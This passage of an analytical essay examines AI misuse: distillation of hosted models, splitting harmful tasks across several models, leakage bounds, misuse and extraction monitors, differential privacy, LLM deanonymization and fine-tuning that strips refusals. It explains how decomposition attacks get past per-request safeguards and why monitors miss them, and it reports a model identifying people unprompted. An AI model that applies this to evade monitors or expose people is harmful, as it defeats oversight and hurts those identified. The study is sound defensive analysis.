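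Missing half of the mistakes is serious in chemistry, where one wrong solvent can ruin the product. The study graded text, and nobody made anything. A PGR of 38.8% also doesn't show how close the trained model came to usable instructions, because the strong model may fall well short of them. There is some evidence that it does. When the researchers graded harmless chemical procedures on their eight-point scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 2.6, while procedures from an expert-checked journal averaged 4.6. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues is another reason for caution, because novices there had good written help and were still no more likely to finish.

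When Kaunismaa and colleagues trained Llama on harmful answers instead, it recovered 50.9% of the gap, compared with 33.7% for a matching set of harmless ones. Withholding the harmful answers would therefore have prevented about a third of the gain. But the choice of strong model mattered more than withholding harmful answers. Harmless answers from the newer Claude 4 Opus brought the same open model to 71.1%, still measured against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On one task it reached about 180%, so it outperformed the older Claude model.

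This complicates the release decision for open weights. A developer can test a model thoroughly and find it harmless at release, but a year later another company can launch a stronger hosted model that supplies better training material for it. Kaunismaa and colleagues suggest that open-weight developers test for this kind of gain before release and allow for future improvements in hosted models. They admit this solution is imperfect because nobody knows how good next year's models will be.

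### Copying closed models on a large scale

Training a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs is called distillation, and developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. In 2026, American companies and officials accused Chinese developers of distilling American models without permission and on a very large scale.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account. Anthropic attributes more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Many of the requests looked ordinary individually, but they stood out because variations of the same request arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed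 at one narrow ability.

In April, a White House memo made a similar accusation against mostly China-based actors, as Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint advisory that added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had named. Later that month, OpenAI published *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, about an operation it first observed in early July. The operators wanted its models' protected reasoning, the internal working that users do not normally see.

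According to Anthropic, the three companies mainly wanted skill in reasoning, coding and using tools, and it does not accuse them of seeking weapons knowledge. It argues that a copied model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so dangerous abilities could spread without them. The experiment by Kaunismaa and colleagues makes this more plausible, because skill that a model learned from harmless answers carried over to harmful tasks. However, the experiment covers only one scientific field and only written work. It is also unclear how much the copying contributed to Chinese models. Anthropic attributes their recent progress "in significant part" to it, and the three agencies call it the core of the companies' strategy. Measuring the contribution would require training the same model with and without the copied answers, which only the accused companies can do.

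If the accusations are broadly right, withdrawing a hosted model does not fully reverse the effects of hosting it. Other models retain what they have already learned from it, and some of the accused companies publish their models' weights. An ecosystem-wide assessment of a hosted model would have to include this.

### Why approving each answer gives no guarantee

Refusal training and output filters usually judge one request or one answer at a time. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, argued that this cannot guarantee safety, because a user who knows how to combine harmless answers can collect them in separate conversations. The method they describe works with one model, whereas Jones and colleagues added a weaker model that will also do the harmful parts.

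A year later, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, gave the argument a mathematical form. They distinguish two kinds of attacker. A *security adversary* tries to force the model to produce a forbidden output, and either gets it or does not. An *inferential adversary* wants to know the answer to a forbidden question and is content to work it out from acceptable answers. Progress of the second kind comes in degrees, so Glukhov and colleagues measure it by how much more probability the attacker gives to the correct answer afterward:

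Leakage = p(after) × log [p(after) ÷ p(before)]

Suppose an attacker faces a question with four possible answers and begins by guessing, so p(before) is 0.25. After some harmless-looking exchanges, p(after) is 0.75. With natural logarithms, the leakage is 0.75 × log 3, or about 0.82. If the exchanges had taught the attacker nothing, the leakage would be zero.

Now suppose a provider could guarantee that no single answer leaks more than a small amount, ε, on average. For k answers from separate conversations, Glukhov and colleagues prove that

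total leakage ≤ kε + D

where D measures how far the answers depend on one another, given what the attacker wants to know. The first term grows with every answer. A limit of 0.01 looks strict, but it allows a total of 1 after a hundred answers, which is more than the attacker in the example needed.

D can be large even if each answer leaks nothing. Suppose one answer contains a random four-digit number, and another contains what to add to each digit, ignoring carries, to get the combination of a safe. Someone with both numbers can open the safe, but either number alone leaves every combination equally likely. No filter that checked the two answers separately could detect the leak, because neither answer reveals anything about the combination by itself.

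The theorem therefore limits what a set of answers can reveal, but a provider cannot enforce that limit by checking answers one at a time. It would have to know how many answers the attacker will collect and how they relate. Some answers may come from other accounts or from other companies' models, which the theorem does not cover. Researchers had met the same problem in privacy, where data releases that are harmless separately can identify people when combined.

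Glukhov and colleagues also prove that a strict limit makes a model less useful to legitimate users. One of their mechanisms sometimes returns a blank instead of the model's answer. If the most revealing answer would leak 0.5 on average and the limit is 0.05, the mechanism can return real answers only 10% of the time, so legitimate users lose 90% of the benefit. Other mechanisms may do better, but under any of them a legitimate user can learn a lot only if what they want to know differs enough from what an attacker wants to know, so vaccine researchers, for example, would lose more than novelists.

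These are worst-case results. They show that a guarantee is impossible on certain terms, not that attackers usually succeed.

### Measuring misuse spread over many requests

Finding out how often attackers succeed takes experiments, and most older test sets are unsuitable. Either an ordinary open-weight model can already answer the questions, so a guarded model has nothing to add, or the guarded model answers without objection, so nobody needs to split anything up. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, started from 4,800 computer-generated questions and kept 50 in biology that weak models got wrong and safety-trained models refused. They define misuse uplift as

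Δ = success rate with the strong model's help − success rate of the weak model alone

This resembles the uplift in trials with people, but the "actor" is now a weak model without safeguards.

GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the questions correctly when asked directly. When a weak model split the questions up and combined GPT-5's answers, the success rate was 50.6%. This difference overstates the uplift because the 1.3% reflects refusals. The uplift should be measured against the weak model alone, which did about as well as guessing. OpenAI's o3-mini answered 77.7% of the questions correctly when asked directly, and splitting raised this only to 81.2%. So splitting helps mainly when the stronger model would otherwise refuse. The questions were multiple choice, and the "correct" answers were those on which several capable models agreed, so the study is weaker evidence about real harm than about refusals.

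Brown and colleagues then tried to detect the attacks. They measured detection by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen harmful item as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing would score 0.5. A standard safety filter that checked each request separately scored 0.60, and 0.76 after training on examples of the same attack. When the detector was also given the most suspicious earlier requests from the same user, the score rose to 0.79, or to 0.86 with a larger model. This improvement assumes that the provider can trace every request to the person who sent it, and attackers who adapted to the detector could still considerably increase the number of false alarms.

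*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) extends the problem to AI agents, which act through tools and may pass work to other agents. It separates direct harm, where a single message is harmful, from harm that someone has spread across many messages, tools and agents. An agent working through a divided task often does something suspicious, such as collecting login details, several steps before the end. The benchmark therefore credits a monitor for flagging any part of the task. This is sensible because a provider wants to stop the work before it is complete.

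### What the defenses can and cannot see

Providers can look for patterns across accounts instead of judging each account separately. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that groups similar activity from different accounts and sends suspicious groups to a language model for review. In simulated traffic, it caught distributed hacking about 30% earlier than a standard monitor and added almost no delay to about 99% of requests. The advantage shrank as innocent traffic grew, and a large provider has far more innocent traffic than the simulation did.

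Campaigns to copy a model through many accounts raise a similar problem of scale. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) tested monitors on real chat records with simulated campaigns added. The best monitor flagged unsophisticated campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks when their accounts made up at least 14% of those it watched, while monitors that judged one account at a time caught almost none. At a share of 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that was both sensitive and reliable, and on a large service the share would usually be far smaller. Groups of honest customers testing a model from several accounts also set off an alarm in about 80% of weeks. The records came from consumer chats, and business traffic may behave differently.

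*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines harmful tasks in cases where a provider cannot tell which accounts belong together. None of the ten monitoring policies it tested both stopped the attacks and kept wrongful refusals within strict limits.

Companies can look at more than the text of requests. Anthropic traced the campaigns it reported in February partly through payment methods, network addresses and timing. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gave early evidence that new methods had cut the data copiers collect by around 90% to 99%. If that reduction lasts, it is a large success against anyone who needs millions of answers, but it is less reassuring about narrow training of the kind Kaunismaa and colleagues tested, which used far fewer answers than these campaigns collected.

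Even a provider with excellent monitoring sees only its own traffic. NSA, CISA and FBI describe companies that deliberately spread their requests over several providers so that no provider would see the whole operation. Providers can respond by sharing what they know, and Anthropic says it passes technical indicators to other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. But in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the harmful half of the work went to an open-weight model, which an attacker can run on a private computer, out of every provider's sight. The hosted model's provider would see requests for ordinary, secure code, and sharing records with every other provider would not reveal the harmful half.

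A provider could refuse the harmless half as well. Kaunismaa and colleagues put their harmless chemistry questions to a demonstration version of Claude with unusually strict filters, and it refused 99.92% of them, including very basic ones. They still obtained enough harmless material from the same system by another route, and the open model they trained on it recovered 49.0% of the gap, compared with 47.2% when they used an unfiltered model's answers. In this case the filters would have made the system nearly useless to legitimate users such as chemistry students and gave no measurable protection against the attack, although they may well have stopped direct requests for weapons instructions, which is what their designers built them for.

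Checking who the user is seems more promising. Kaunismaa and colleagues suggest that providers verify customers' identities or reserve models' advanced scientific abilities for people they have vetted. A verified chemist could then get full answers, and a banned customer would find it harder to return under another name. These checks would make access harder for people who have good reasons to stay anonymous or who lack an institution to vouch for them, and a vetted customer could still pass the answers on.

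How much these results matter depends on why the developer considers its model safe to release. If the model cannot give dangerous help even without its safeguards, a weaker model is unlikely to get such help from it. The experiments weaken that kind of safety case only somewhat, because two models may complement each other in other ways, such as by having different tools or information. The results apply more directly if the developer believes the model would be dangerous without safeguards and relies on them to contain it, as Anthropic does for known chemical and biological weapons. The safeguards may work as intended on every request, but a user could still get dangerous help by combining the model's outputs with those of another company's model.

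Jones and colleagues recommend that developers test new models together with a wide range of existing ones, and repeat the tests for as long as a model remains in use, because every later release by any developer creates new pairs. If ten models are available, an eleventh adds ten pairs, not counting larger groups or fine-tuned copies. Developers would have to choose a few models to pair with the new one, and the obvious first choice is the strongest open-weight model that doesn't refuse requests.

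## What re-identification research learned about combining releases

Hospitals, statistics offices and companies often release records about people for research after removing names and addresses. Re-identification means working out whom such a record describes, usually by matching it with other information. As with pairs of AI models, releases can each be harmless alone but cause harm when joined. Privacy researchers have worked on this problem since the 1990s and, unlike AI developers, they have a mathematical guarantee that still holds when releases are combined.

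### How a record without a name leads to a person

In the 1990s, a Massachusetts agency that bought health insurance for state employees held medical records on about 135,000 employees and family members. Because it believed the records were anonymous, it gave a copy to researchers and sold one to industry. Sweeney (2002), in *k-Anonymity*, describes paying twenty dollars for the voter list for Cambridge, where the governor, William Weld, lived. Both files gave birth date, sex and ZIP code. Six voters had Weld's birth date, three of them were men, and Weld was the only one of those three in his ZIP code. Anyone with both files could look up his diagnoses and medications.

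The voter list contained no medical information and the medical file contained no names, so neither release was alarming on its own. The details that linked them were ordinary, too. Sweeney found that birth date alone singled out 12% of voters on the Cambridge list. Birth date and gender singled out 29%, birth date and five-digit ZIP code 69%, and birth date and full postal code 97%. A hundred years of birth dates, two genders and five ZIP codes give 365,000 possible combinations, far more than Cambridge's 54,805 voters, so many voters had a combination that no one else shared.

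Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, extended the estimate to the whole country with 1990 census data. About 87% of Americans, or 216 million of 248 million, probably had a unique combination of ZIP code, gender and date of birth. With county in place of ZIP code, the share fell to 18%.

A single match in one file is strong evidence of who someone is, but not proof. Another man could have shared Weld's details and been missing from the voter list because he had never registered. The match also requires a second file that includes names. Without the voter list, Weld's record would have been just as unusual but much harder to link to him.

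Sweeney's remedy was k-anonymity. The publisher lists the quasi-identifiers, which are attributes, such as birth date and ZIP code, that name nobody but could link a record to outside sources. A release is k-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifier values in it appears in at least k records. Publishers usually achieve this by making values less specific, for example by giving a year of birth instead of a date. In one of Sweeney's examples, with k = 2, two records describe black men born in 1965 who live in ZIP codes starting with 0214. One record lists chest pain and the other shortness of breath, so a neighbor who knows that a man fits the description cannot tell which record is his.

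The same example shows a weakness. Two black women born in 1965 also share a group, and both have hypertension, so a neighbor of either woman learns her diagnosis without working out which record is hers.

A deeper problem is that the publisher has to know which attributes an outsider could find elsewhere. Sweeney assumes the publisher does know, while conceding that a data holder "cannot always know what each recipient of the data knows". The assumption is reasonable for birth dates and postal codes, but it proved wrong for movie ratings.

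### Eight movies

In October 2006, Netflix, then a DVD rental service, published about 100 million ratings by 480,189 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. It had replaced the subscribers' names with numbers, and it told the public that even people who knew all their own ratings probably couldn't find themselves reliably. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, tested that claim. (The first of them is the Arvind Narayanan who later argued that AI safety is not a property of a model.)

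An attacker could single out 99% of subscribers' records by knowing eight of each subscriber's ratings and their dates to within 14 days, even if two of the ratings were completely wrong. Two ratings with dates accurate to three days were enough for 68%. Without any dates, an attacker could still single out 84% by being right about six of eight movies outside the 500 most popular.

So little information is enough because each subscriber has rated a tiny fraction of the available movies, and hardly any two people choose the same ones. Blurring the data doesn't help much. A colleague could mention any of the thousands of movies, so every rating is a potential quasi-identifier. Making each person's list match several others would destroy the differences in taste that the contest needed.

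These percentages measure how distinctive the records are to an attacker who already has the clues. The study has much less evidence about getting the clues. Narayanan and Shmatikov compared the data with the public ratings of a few dozen users of the Internet Movie Database, a website where people review films, and found two strong matches. They had no list of true identities to check these against, and they present the result as a proof of concept that does not show what share of users an attacker could identify. Still, the result shows that the clues were public for some people, who had posted a few opinions under their own names without expecting these to reveal everything else they had watched.

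### Two safe tables and one exposed patient

In both cases, the outside information included names, and nobody had tried to anonymize it. Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy*, asked what happens when every publisher anonymizes its data. In their invented example, two hospitals in the same city each publish a k-anonymous table of patients' conditions. Alice is 28, lives in ZIP code 13012 and has visited both. Her employer knows all this and looks in each table for the group of records that must include hers.

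| | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest group allowed | 4 patients | 6 patients |
| Alice's group | ZIP codes starting with 130, under 30 | ZIP codes starting with 130, under 35 |
| Conditions in that group | AIDS, heart disease, viral infection (2) | AIDS, flu, tuberculosis (2), cancer (2) |
| What this table alone tells her employer | One of three conditions | One of four conditions |

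AIDS is the only diagnosis in both groups, so the employer learns that she has it. Hospital 2's larger groups did not prevent this. Each hospital kept its promise, and neither could have found the problem by examining its own table, because the exposure depends on what the other hospital published.

To see how often this would happen with real records, Ganta and colleagues took two census databases and treated occupation as the secret. From each they drew two samples that had 5,000 people in common, anonymized the samples separately with k = 5, and then intersected the groups. This revealed the exact occupation of around 12% of the people in both samples in one database and around 60% in the other. It narrowed the possible occupations to four or fewer for more than 60% of them in the first database and about 95% in the second.

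One database listed 14 occupations and the other listed 247. With only 14, a large group was likely to contain nearly all of them, so intersecting two such groups ruled out few of them. Hospital records probably resemble the worse case, the database with 247, because a diagnosis code can take hundreds of values. But the experiment favors the attacker by assuming that the attacker knows who is in both samples and can always find the right group. For one common way of forming groups, a simple method found the right group about 70% of the time.

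Larger groups reduce the exposure but also blur the data for everyone. Two stricter versions of k-anonymity, which also control the mix of sensitive values within each group, leaked somewhat less, but still a good deal. They also blurred the data much more. In the database with 247 occupations, the average group grew from 45 people to about 450 under one version and nearly 1,300 under the other.

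Sweeney had already noticed that combining two k-anonymous versions of the same table can break their anonymity, and she proposed basing each new release on the earlier ones. That works for one publisher with good records, but not for two hospitals that have never been in contact, or for a hospital whose data someone will later combine with a table that does not exist yet.

### A guarantee that holds whatever the attacker knows

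Differential privacy avoids guessing about the attacker by limiting what the release itself can reveal. The publisher produces each statistic with an algorithm, A, that adds random noise. Take any two databases, D₁ and D₂, that differ only in one person's record, and any set of possible outputs, S. The algorithm is ε-differentially private if

Pr[A(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D₂) ∈ S]

Pr is the probability over the random noise, e is about 2.718, and ε (epsilon) is a number the publisher chooses. If ε is 0.1, e^ε is about 1.11, so the contents of one person's record can make any result at most about 11% more likely. If ε is 0, the output doesn't depend on the data at all, so it is perfectly private but useless.

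Suppose a hospital reports that exactly 120 of its patients have a certain disease. An attacker who already knows the status of every patient except Alice, and has counted 119 cases, now knows that she has it. If the hospital instead adds noise with a typical size of 14, it might publish 131 whether the true number is 119 or 120, so the attacker learns almost nothing about Alice.

Ganta and colleagues prove the general version by treating outside knowledge as starting beliefs. Before the release, the attacker gives each possible database a probability based on gossip, newspapers or another hospital's tables. After seeing the output, the attacker multiplies each probability by the chance that the database would have produced that output, then rescales the results to total 1. Removing Alice's record changes each of those chances by a factor of at most e^ε, so the attacker's conclusions are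 nearly the same whether or not the hospital used her record. This holds for any starting beliefs, so the proof also covers information that nobody has published yet.

Combining releases does weaken the protection, but at a known rate. If each release uses fresh noise, the probability of seeing a particular series of outputs is the product of the separate probabilities, and so the bounds multiply. Ten releases with ε = 0.1 give

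e^0.1 × e^0.1 × … × e^0.1 (ten times) = e^(10 × 0.1) = e^1 ≈ 2.72

The epsilons add up. Including Alice's record can raise the chance of a given result from 10% to at most 11.1% for one release, and to at most 27.2% for a series of ten.

The ten publishers don't need to know about each other for this to hold. But someone has to keep track of the total to keep it low, and independent publishers have nobody to do that. If a hundred hospitals each chose 0.1, the total for a patient in all their files would be 10, and e^10 is about 22,000, which gives the patient almost no protection. In the terms used for AI models, differential privacy limits the marginal risk of a release whatever the baseline, but it doesn't limit the total risk unless someone also limits the number of releases.

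Differential privacy hides what the data show about Alice but deliberately preserves what they show about people in general. If a study finds that smokers get a certain disease, an insurer who knows that Alice smokes can charge her more, whether or not she took part. Protection is also weaker for people whose records reveal information about each other. For a family of five, the bound on the ratio rises to e^(5ε). And a careful release cannot repair an earlier careless one. If Hospital 1 has already published exact records, Hospital 2 can promise only that its own release will add little to what those records reveal.

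This protection makes published counts less accurate. The usual method adds noise with a standard deviation of √2 ÷ ε, which is about 1.4 when ε is 1 and about 14 when ε is 0.1. An agency that wants to keep the total ε at 1 can therefore answer one question with a typical error of 1.4, ten questions with a typical error of 14 each, or a hundred with a typical error of 141 each. An error of 14 hardly matters in a count of 50,000 flu cases, but it ruins a count of 20 people with a rare disease. Better methods reduce the error, especially for large numbers of related questions, but counts of small groups are always distorted the most.

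### Whose abilities the law counts

Privacy law mostly doesn't require this kind of guarantee. It lets publishers treat data as anonymous if identification is unlikely enough, which raises the question of who would be doing the identifying.

In *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, asks publishers to imagine a "motivated intruder" who is reasonably competent, has access to the internet, libraries and public documents, and is willing to make inquiries, for instance by talking to people who know the data subject. Examples include stalkers, estranged partners and investigative journalists. The intruder has no special skills by default, but if the data are valuable, publishers should also consider people who would use specialist equipment or break the law.

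The test is broader than an uplift trial because it lets the intruder use AI chatbots and anonymous data that other organizations have released. A publisher must therefore consider combinations from the start, and must reconsider its decision when new data sets or attacks appear. In one of the guidance's examples, a public authority answers the same researcher's request for statistics on a program three years running but refuses in the fourth, because the program now has fewer participants and press coverage has made them easier to recognize and more interesting to identify.

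US health data rules refer to a different person, the "anticipated recipient". HHS, the US health department, explains in its guidance that an expert must find a "very small" risk that this recipient could identify anyone using the data and "other reasonably available information". There is no numerical limit. The same data may pass in one state but not in another, since voter lists are free in North Carolina and cost over $15,000 in Wisconsin. Some experts put an end date on their findings because computing and outside data change. An expert who prepares two versions of a data set, such as one with exact ages and rough locations and one with the reverse, must ensure that nobody can merge them to identify a patient.

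This standard is quite demanding while the data stay with the recipient the expert had in mind. But once data qualify as de-identified, the health privacy rule no longer restricts what anyone does with them, so the recipient may pass them on to someone the expert never considered unless a contract forbids it. A developer that tests an open-weight model on one kind of user takes a similar risk, because other kinds of users can also get the model.

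Publishers can also use a route called Safe Harbor. They remove 18 kinds of identifiers, including names, most dates and almost all location details below the level of a state, and must not actually know of a way to identify someone from what is left. The National Committee on Vital and Health Statistics (2017), which advises the government, calls this the most common approach. It is cheap and easy to check. But it doesn't take into account who will get the data or what else they have, so it can remove too much for a locked research facility and too little for the open internet.

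The debate in the European Union is over whether the same data can be personal for one organization and anonymous for another. This matters most for pseudonymized data, where a code replaces the name and someone keeps the key. The absolute view holds that the data remain personal for everyone as long as anybody can identify the people in them, while the relative view holds that it depends on what the organization holding the data could reasonably do to identify them.

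This issue reached the Court of Justice in a case that followed the 2017 collapse of Banco Popular Español. The EU's Single Resolution Board (SRB) had collected comments from the bank's former shareholders and creditors and sent some of them, in pseudonymized form, to the consultancy Deloitte. People complained that nobody had told them about the transfer. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) agreed, treating the comments as personal data in Deloitte's hands. The EU's General Court sided with the board in 2023. According to Mondaq's summary of that ruling, the test was whether Deloitte itself had realistic and lawful means to identify anyone, and the court found that it did not.

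On appeal, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) holds that pseudonymized data need not be personal data "in all cases and for every person", because pseudonymization may prevent others from identifying anyone. But the duty to inform people arises when an organization collects their data, so it depends on whether that organization can identify them at that point. The board could, so it had to tell them about Deloitte whether or not Deloitte could identify them. The court therefore set aside the General Court's judgment and sent the case back.

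Chiara (2025), in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach*, and a note in the Global Privacy Law Review, *Case C-413/23 P, EDPS v. SRB*, both describe the ruling as a win for the relative view. According to an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, reposted as *More or less personal…* (2025), the ruling departs from data protection authorities' long-standing position that pseudonymized data is always personal. These readings are right about the definition of personal data, but the ruling's treatment of duties is not purely relative, because the relevant viewpoint depends on the obligation. Deloitte's duties depend on its own means of identifying people, but the board could not escape its duties by arguing that Deloitte didn't know who those people were.

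An AI regulator could make a similar distinction. A company that customizes a model for one hospital might reasonably judge its risk by what that hospital's staff could do with it, while the original developer is responsible for everyone it makes the weights available to.

### Are intruder tests good enough?

Defenders of these tests think famous attacks have given de-identification a worse reputation than it deserves. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, accepts in *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices* that publishing sensitive data is risky and calls Sweeney's work important, but does not consider that work an indictment of de-identification.

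The Weld case supports this. The medical file contained full birth dates and five-digit ZIP codes, which Safe Harbor would now remove. HHS cites an estimate that over 50% of Americans are unique in their full birth date, sex and five-digit ZIP code, a more conservative figure than Sweeney's 87%. With only the year of birth and the first three digits of the ZIP code, the estimate falls to about 0.04%. A fairly modest loss of detail therefore makes this attack at least a thousand times less likely to single someone out. An absolute standard that forbade the release because someone might still succeed would greatly hinder medical research and prevent very little harm.

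Defenders can also point out that the alarming percentages usually describe what an attacker could do with the right clues, which real attackers have to find. The ICO similarly tells publishers to ignore purely hypothetical ways of identifying people.

The main reply is that the 0.04% covers only three attributes. It does not account for a patient's sequence of hospital visits, a free-text note, or a list of 200 movies. These identify people equally well, and a publisher who has dealt with the known quasi-identifiers may not notice. An expert could also examine each of the two hospitals' tables honestly, approve it, and be wrong about the risk of releasing both.

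Intruder tests seem adequate for simple tables with a few well-understood columns, particularly if the publisher controls who gets them. They are weakest for rich data that anyone can download. The regulators partly accept this. The ICO wants much more caution with public releases, since it is "almost impossible" to retract data that later turn out to identify people. But publishers still have to decide how cautious to be based on assumptions about the intruder, and those assumptions changed quickly in 2026.

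### The same data, a more capable intruder

On December 4, 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about how they use AI, 125 of them with scientists, after removing some identifying details. The following month, *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) reported linking six of 24 interviews with scientists to specific published works, which in some cases identified the person interviewed. Li used widely available language models that could search the web.

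In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the scientists in 33 of the interviews, and judged that they had named nine correctly and two wrongly. They also ran a larger test on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their professional profiles. After the researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers, their system named 226 people correctly, or 67%, and about 90% of the names it gave were right. The system cost between one and four dollars per profile. The researchers say that these users are much easier to find than most people with pseudonyms because they had never tried to hide. The success rate would probably be far lower for people who had tried to hide.

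The models can do in minutes what might take a skilled investigator hours, so someone could now do it to thousands of people who were never worth an investigator's time. Lermen and colleagues don't claim that the models notice anything a skilled investigator would miss.

The Netflix data allow a more direct comparison with earlier methods. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave language models small, inaccurate samples of a subscriber's ratings and asked them to find the matching record among 1,000. With only two ratings, GPT-5 found the right record 79.2% of the time, compared with 53.3% for Claude 4.5 and between 56.0% and 60.2% for Narayanan and Shmatikov's purpose-built method, depending on its settings. With eight ratings, all three succeeded at least 97% of the time. The full data set is far larger than 1,000 records, so the results don't establish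 that an attacker could find 79% of Netflix's subscribers. They do show that by 2025 a general-purpose model with plain instructions could match or beat a specialist's method from 2008.

Ko and colleagues also returned to search histories that the internet company AOL had released in 2006. They chose 40 histories that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests. From these, a model identified ten people whose identities the researchers could confirm from public evidence. Because of how the histories were chosen, ten out of 40 is not a usable estimate for AOL's users in general. But these people's searches had been public, unchanged, for two decades.

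Ko and colleagues also found that identification can happen without an intruder. In an artificial test where the user asked for an ordinary analysis and never mentioned identities, Claude 4.5 linked the records to the right person in 16 of 20 cases. A legal test that starts from someone's motive doesn't obviously cover an analyst who learns a name by accident.

*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) is the largest of these studies and has the best information about correct answers. Wen and Li created its 822 artificial interviews from public facts about real people, so they knew whom each one described. The five strongest of 15 model configurations named the right person in 47.0% to 48.3% of the interviews. Two of those five used open-weight models, so no provider could block such use. Three open-weight models could name between 15% and 28% of the people without searching the web, from what they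 had learned in training.

Wen and Li also checked all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews and could verify matches for only 43, or 3.4%. Part of the gap exists because the people behind the artificial interviews had websites and had introduced themselves publicly online, and part because researchers can confirm a match only if the evidence is public. The true risk for an ordinary participant is probably much nearer to 3% than to 48%, but that may not hold for someone who talks about a distinctive project.

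The usual defenses worked poorly. Wen and Li masked all the names of people, places and organizations in a sample of interviews that models had been able to identify. For 85.3% of them, at least one model still succeeded. Telling the models to respect privacy worked better and cut the average success rate from 75.1% to 21.6%. But an intruder would leave that instruction out, and in 37% of the answers that withheld the name, the model had already found it during its search.

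Defenses are also changing. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) describes a system that uses an AI agent to find details that identify someone, then rewrites them. This can help with unpublished interviews, but not with copies that people have already downloaded.

A publisher in 2006 could have applied the motivated intruder test in good faith and concluded that a reasonably competent person would have little success identifying people from half a million lists of movie ratings. By 2026, such a person could use a language model. The ICO's guidance allows for this change in principle, since a method counts for more as it becomes cheaper and more practical. Data that were anonymous when released can therefore become personal later, even though the publisher has done nothing new and can no longer prevent it.

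### How far the comparison with AI models goes

There are good reasons to think that misuse of general-purpose models has no equivalent of differential privacy, meaning no number that each developer could calculate for its own model and that would add up across models.

Privacy research starts from a defined secret, such as Alice's diagnosis in the hospital example, and differential privacy is defined by comparing two databases that differ only in her record. Misuse has no equivalent secret, because a model that can write software or explain chemistry may contribute to thousands of harms, most of which nobody has listed, and removing any single record would not make it safe. Researchers can define a secret for a narrow case, as Glukhov and colleagues did with a forbidden question, but even then, checking answers one at a time cannot enforce a limit on total leakage.

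The addition rule also fails for AI models, because a model's uplift depends on what else the attacker has. In differential privacy, ε is an upper limit on privacy loss that holds regardless of the attacker's other resources. In the code experiment by Jones and colleagues, adding Claude 3 Opus multiplied Llama 2 70B's best success rate by about 13 but Mixtral's by only 1.2, so no single number for Claude 3 Opus could have predicted both results.

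Differential privacy hides facts about individuals but lets general knowledge through, so researchers can still use the data. With AI misuse, the general knowledge itself is often dangerous. The chemistry that helps a student is largely the same chemistry that helps someone make a weapon, so adding noise to obscure it from the weapon maker would also obscure it from the student.

AI misuse is in some ways less worrying than the comparison with re-identification suggests. Alice is harmed as soon as her employer works out her diagnosis, but someone who gets a good explanation from a model usually still has to build, test or deliver something. Much can go wrong in those steps, as it did for the novices in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. Defenders can also use a released model to repair weaknesses, whereas Alice gains nothing from a second hospital's table.

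The history of re-identification is therefore a poor source of formulas for AI, but it is good evidence about one kind of mistake. Competent people examined a release, judged it safe against the person they had in mind, and were wrong because of information they did not control. This happened with medical records, movie ratings and interviews, and the two-hospital example shows that it can happen even when every publisher follows the rules. The mistake does not depend on there being a defined secret or a loss that adds up, so there is little reason to expect AI developers to avoid it.

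Privacy regulators have responded mainly by treating controlled access differently from public release and by asking publishers to repeat their assessments. Both ideas apply to AI, but repeated assessment is much more useful for hosted models, because a developer cannot withdraw weights once they are published.

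## What fine-tuning adds to an open-weight model

Anyone who downloads a model's published weights can change them by training the model further, whereas a hospital's released records stay the same even as outside information accumulates around them. After further training, the developer's tests cover an older version of the model than the one people are using. How well the developer can predict the result depends on what the extra training does.

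### Three effects that look alike in a test score

Further training can raise a model's score on a harmful task in three ways. It can remove refusals, so the model gives answers it could already give. It can bring out ability the model has but rarely shows, for instance by teaching it to search the web properly or to persist with a long problem. It can also add knowledge or skill the model lacked.

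Suppose a model scores R on the task as released and C once it complies with every request. Let B be the best score anyone could get from the complying model using only what it already knows, and N its score after it has learned new material. The total gain is then

N − R = (C − R) + (B − C) + (N − B)

In an invented example, R = 2, C = 30, B = 38 and N = 45. Of the 43 points gained (N − R), 28 come from removing refusals (C − R), eight from bringing out existing ability (B − C) and seven from new ability (N − B).

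Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) use the term *safety gap* for the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them, and have published software for estimating it. In the formula this is C − R, the easiest part to measure. Nobody knows B exactly, because nobody can try every way of using a model. An evaluator who stops testing too early will underestimate B, and may later conclude that training added an ability the model had from the start. The amount of training is a rough clue, since a skill that appears after a few dozen examples was probably in the model already.

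A developer can find out some of this before release by removing the refusals and seeing what the model knows. It can also try hard to bring out hidden ability, although other people may try harder. But it can't test the effect of data it doesn't have.

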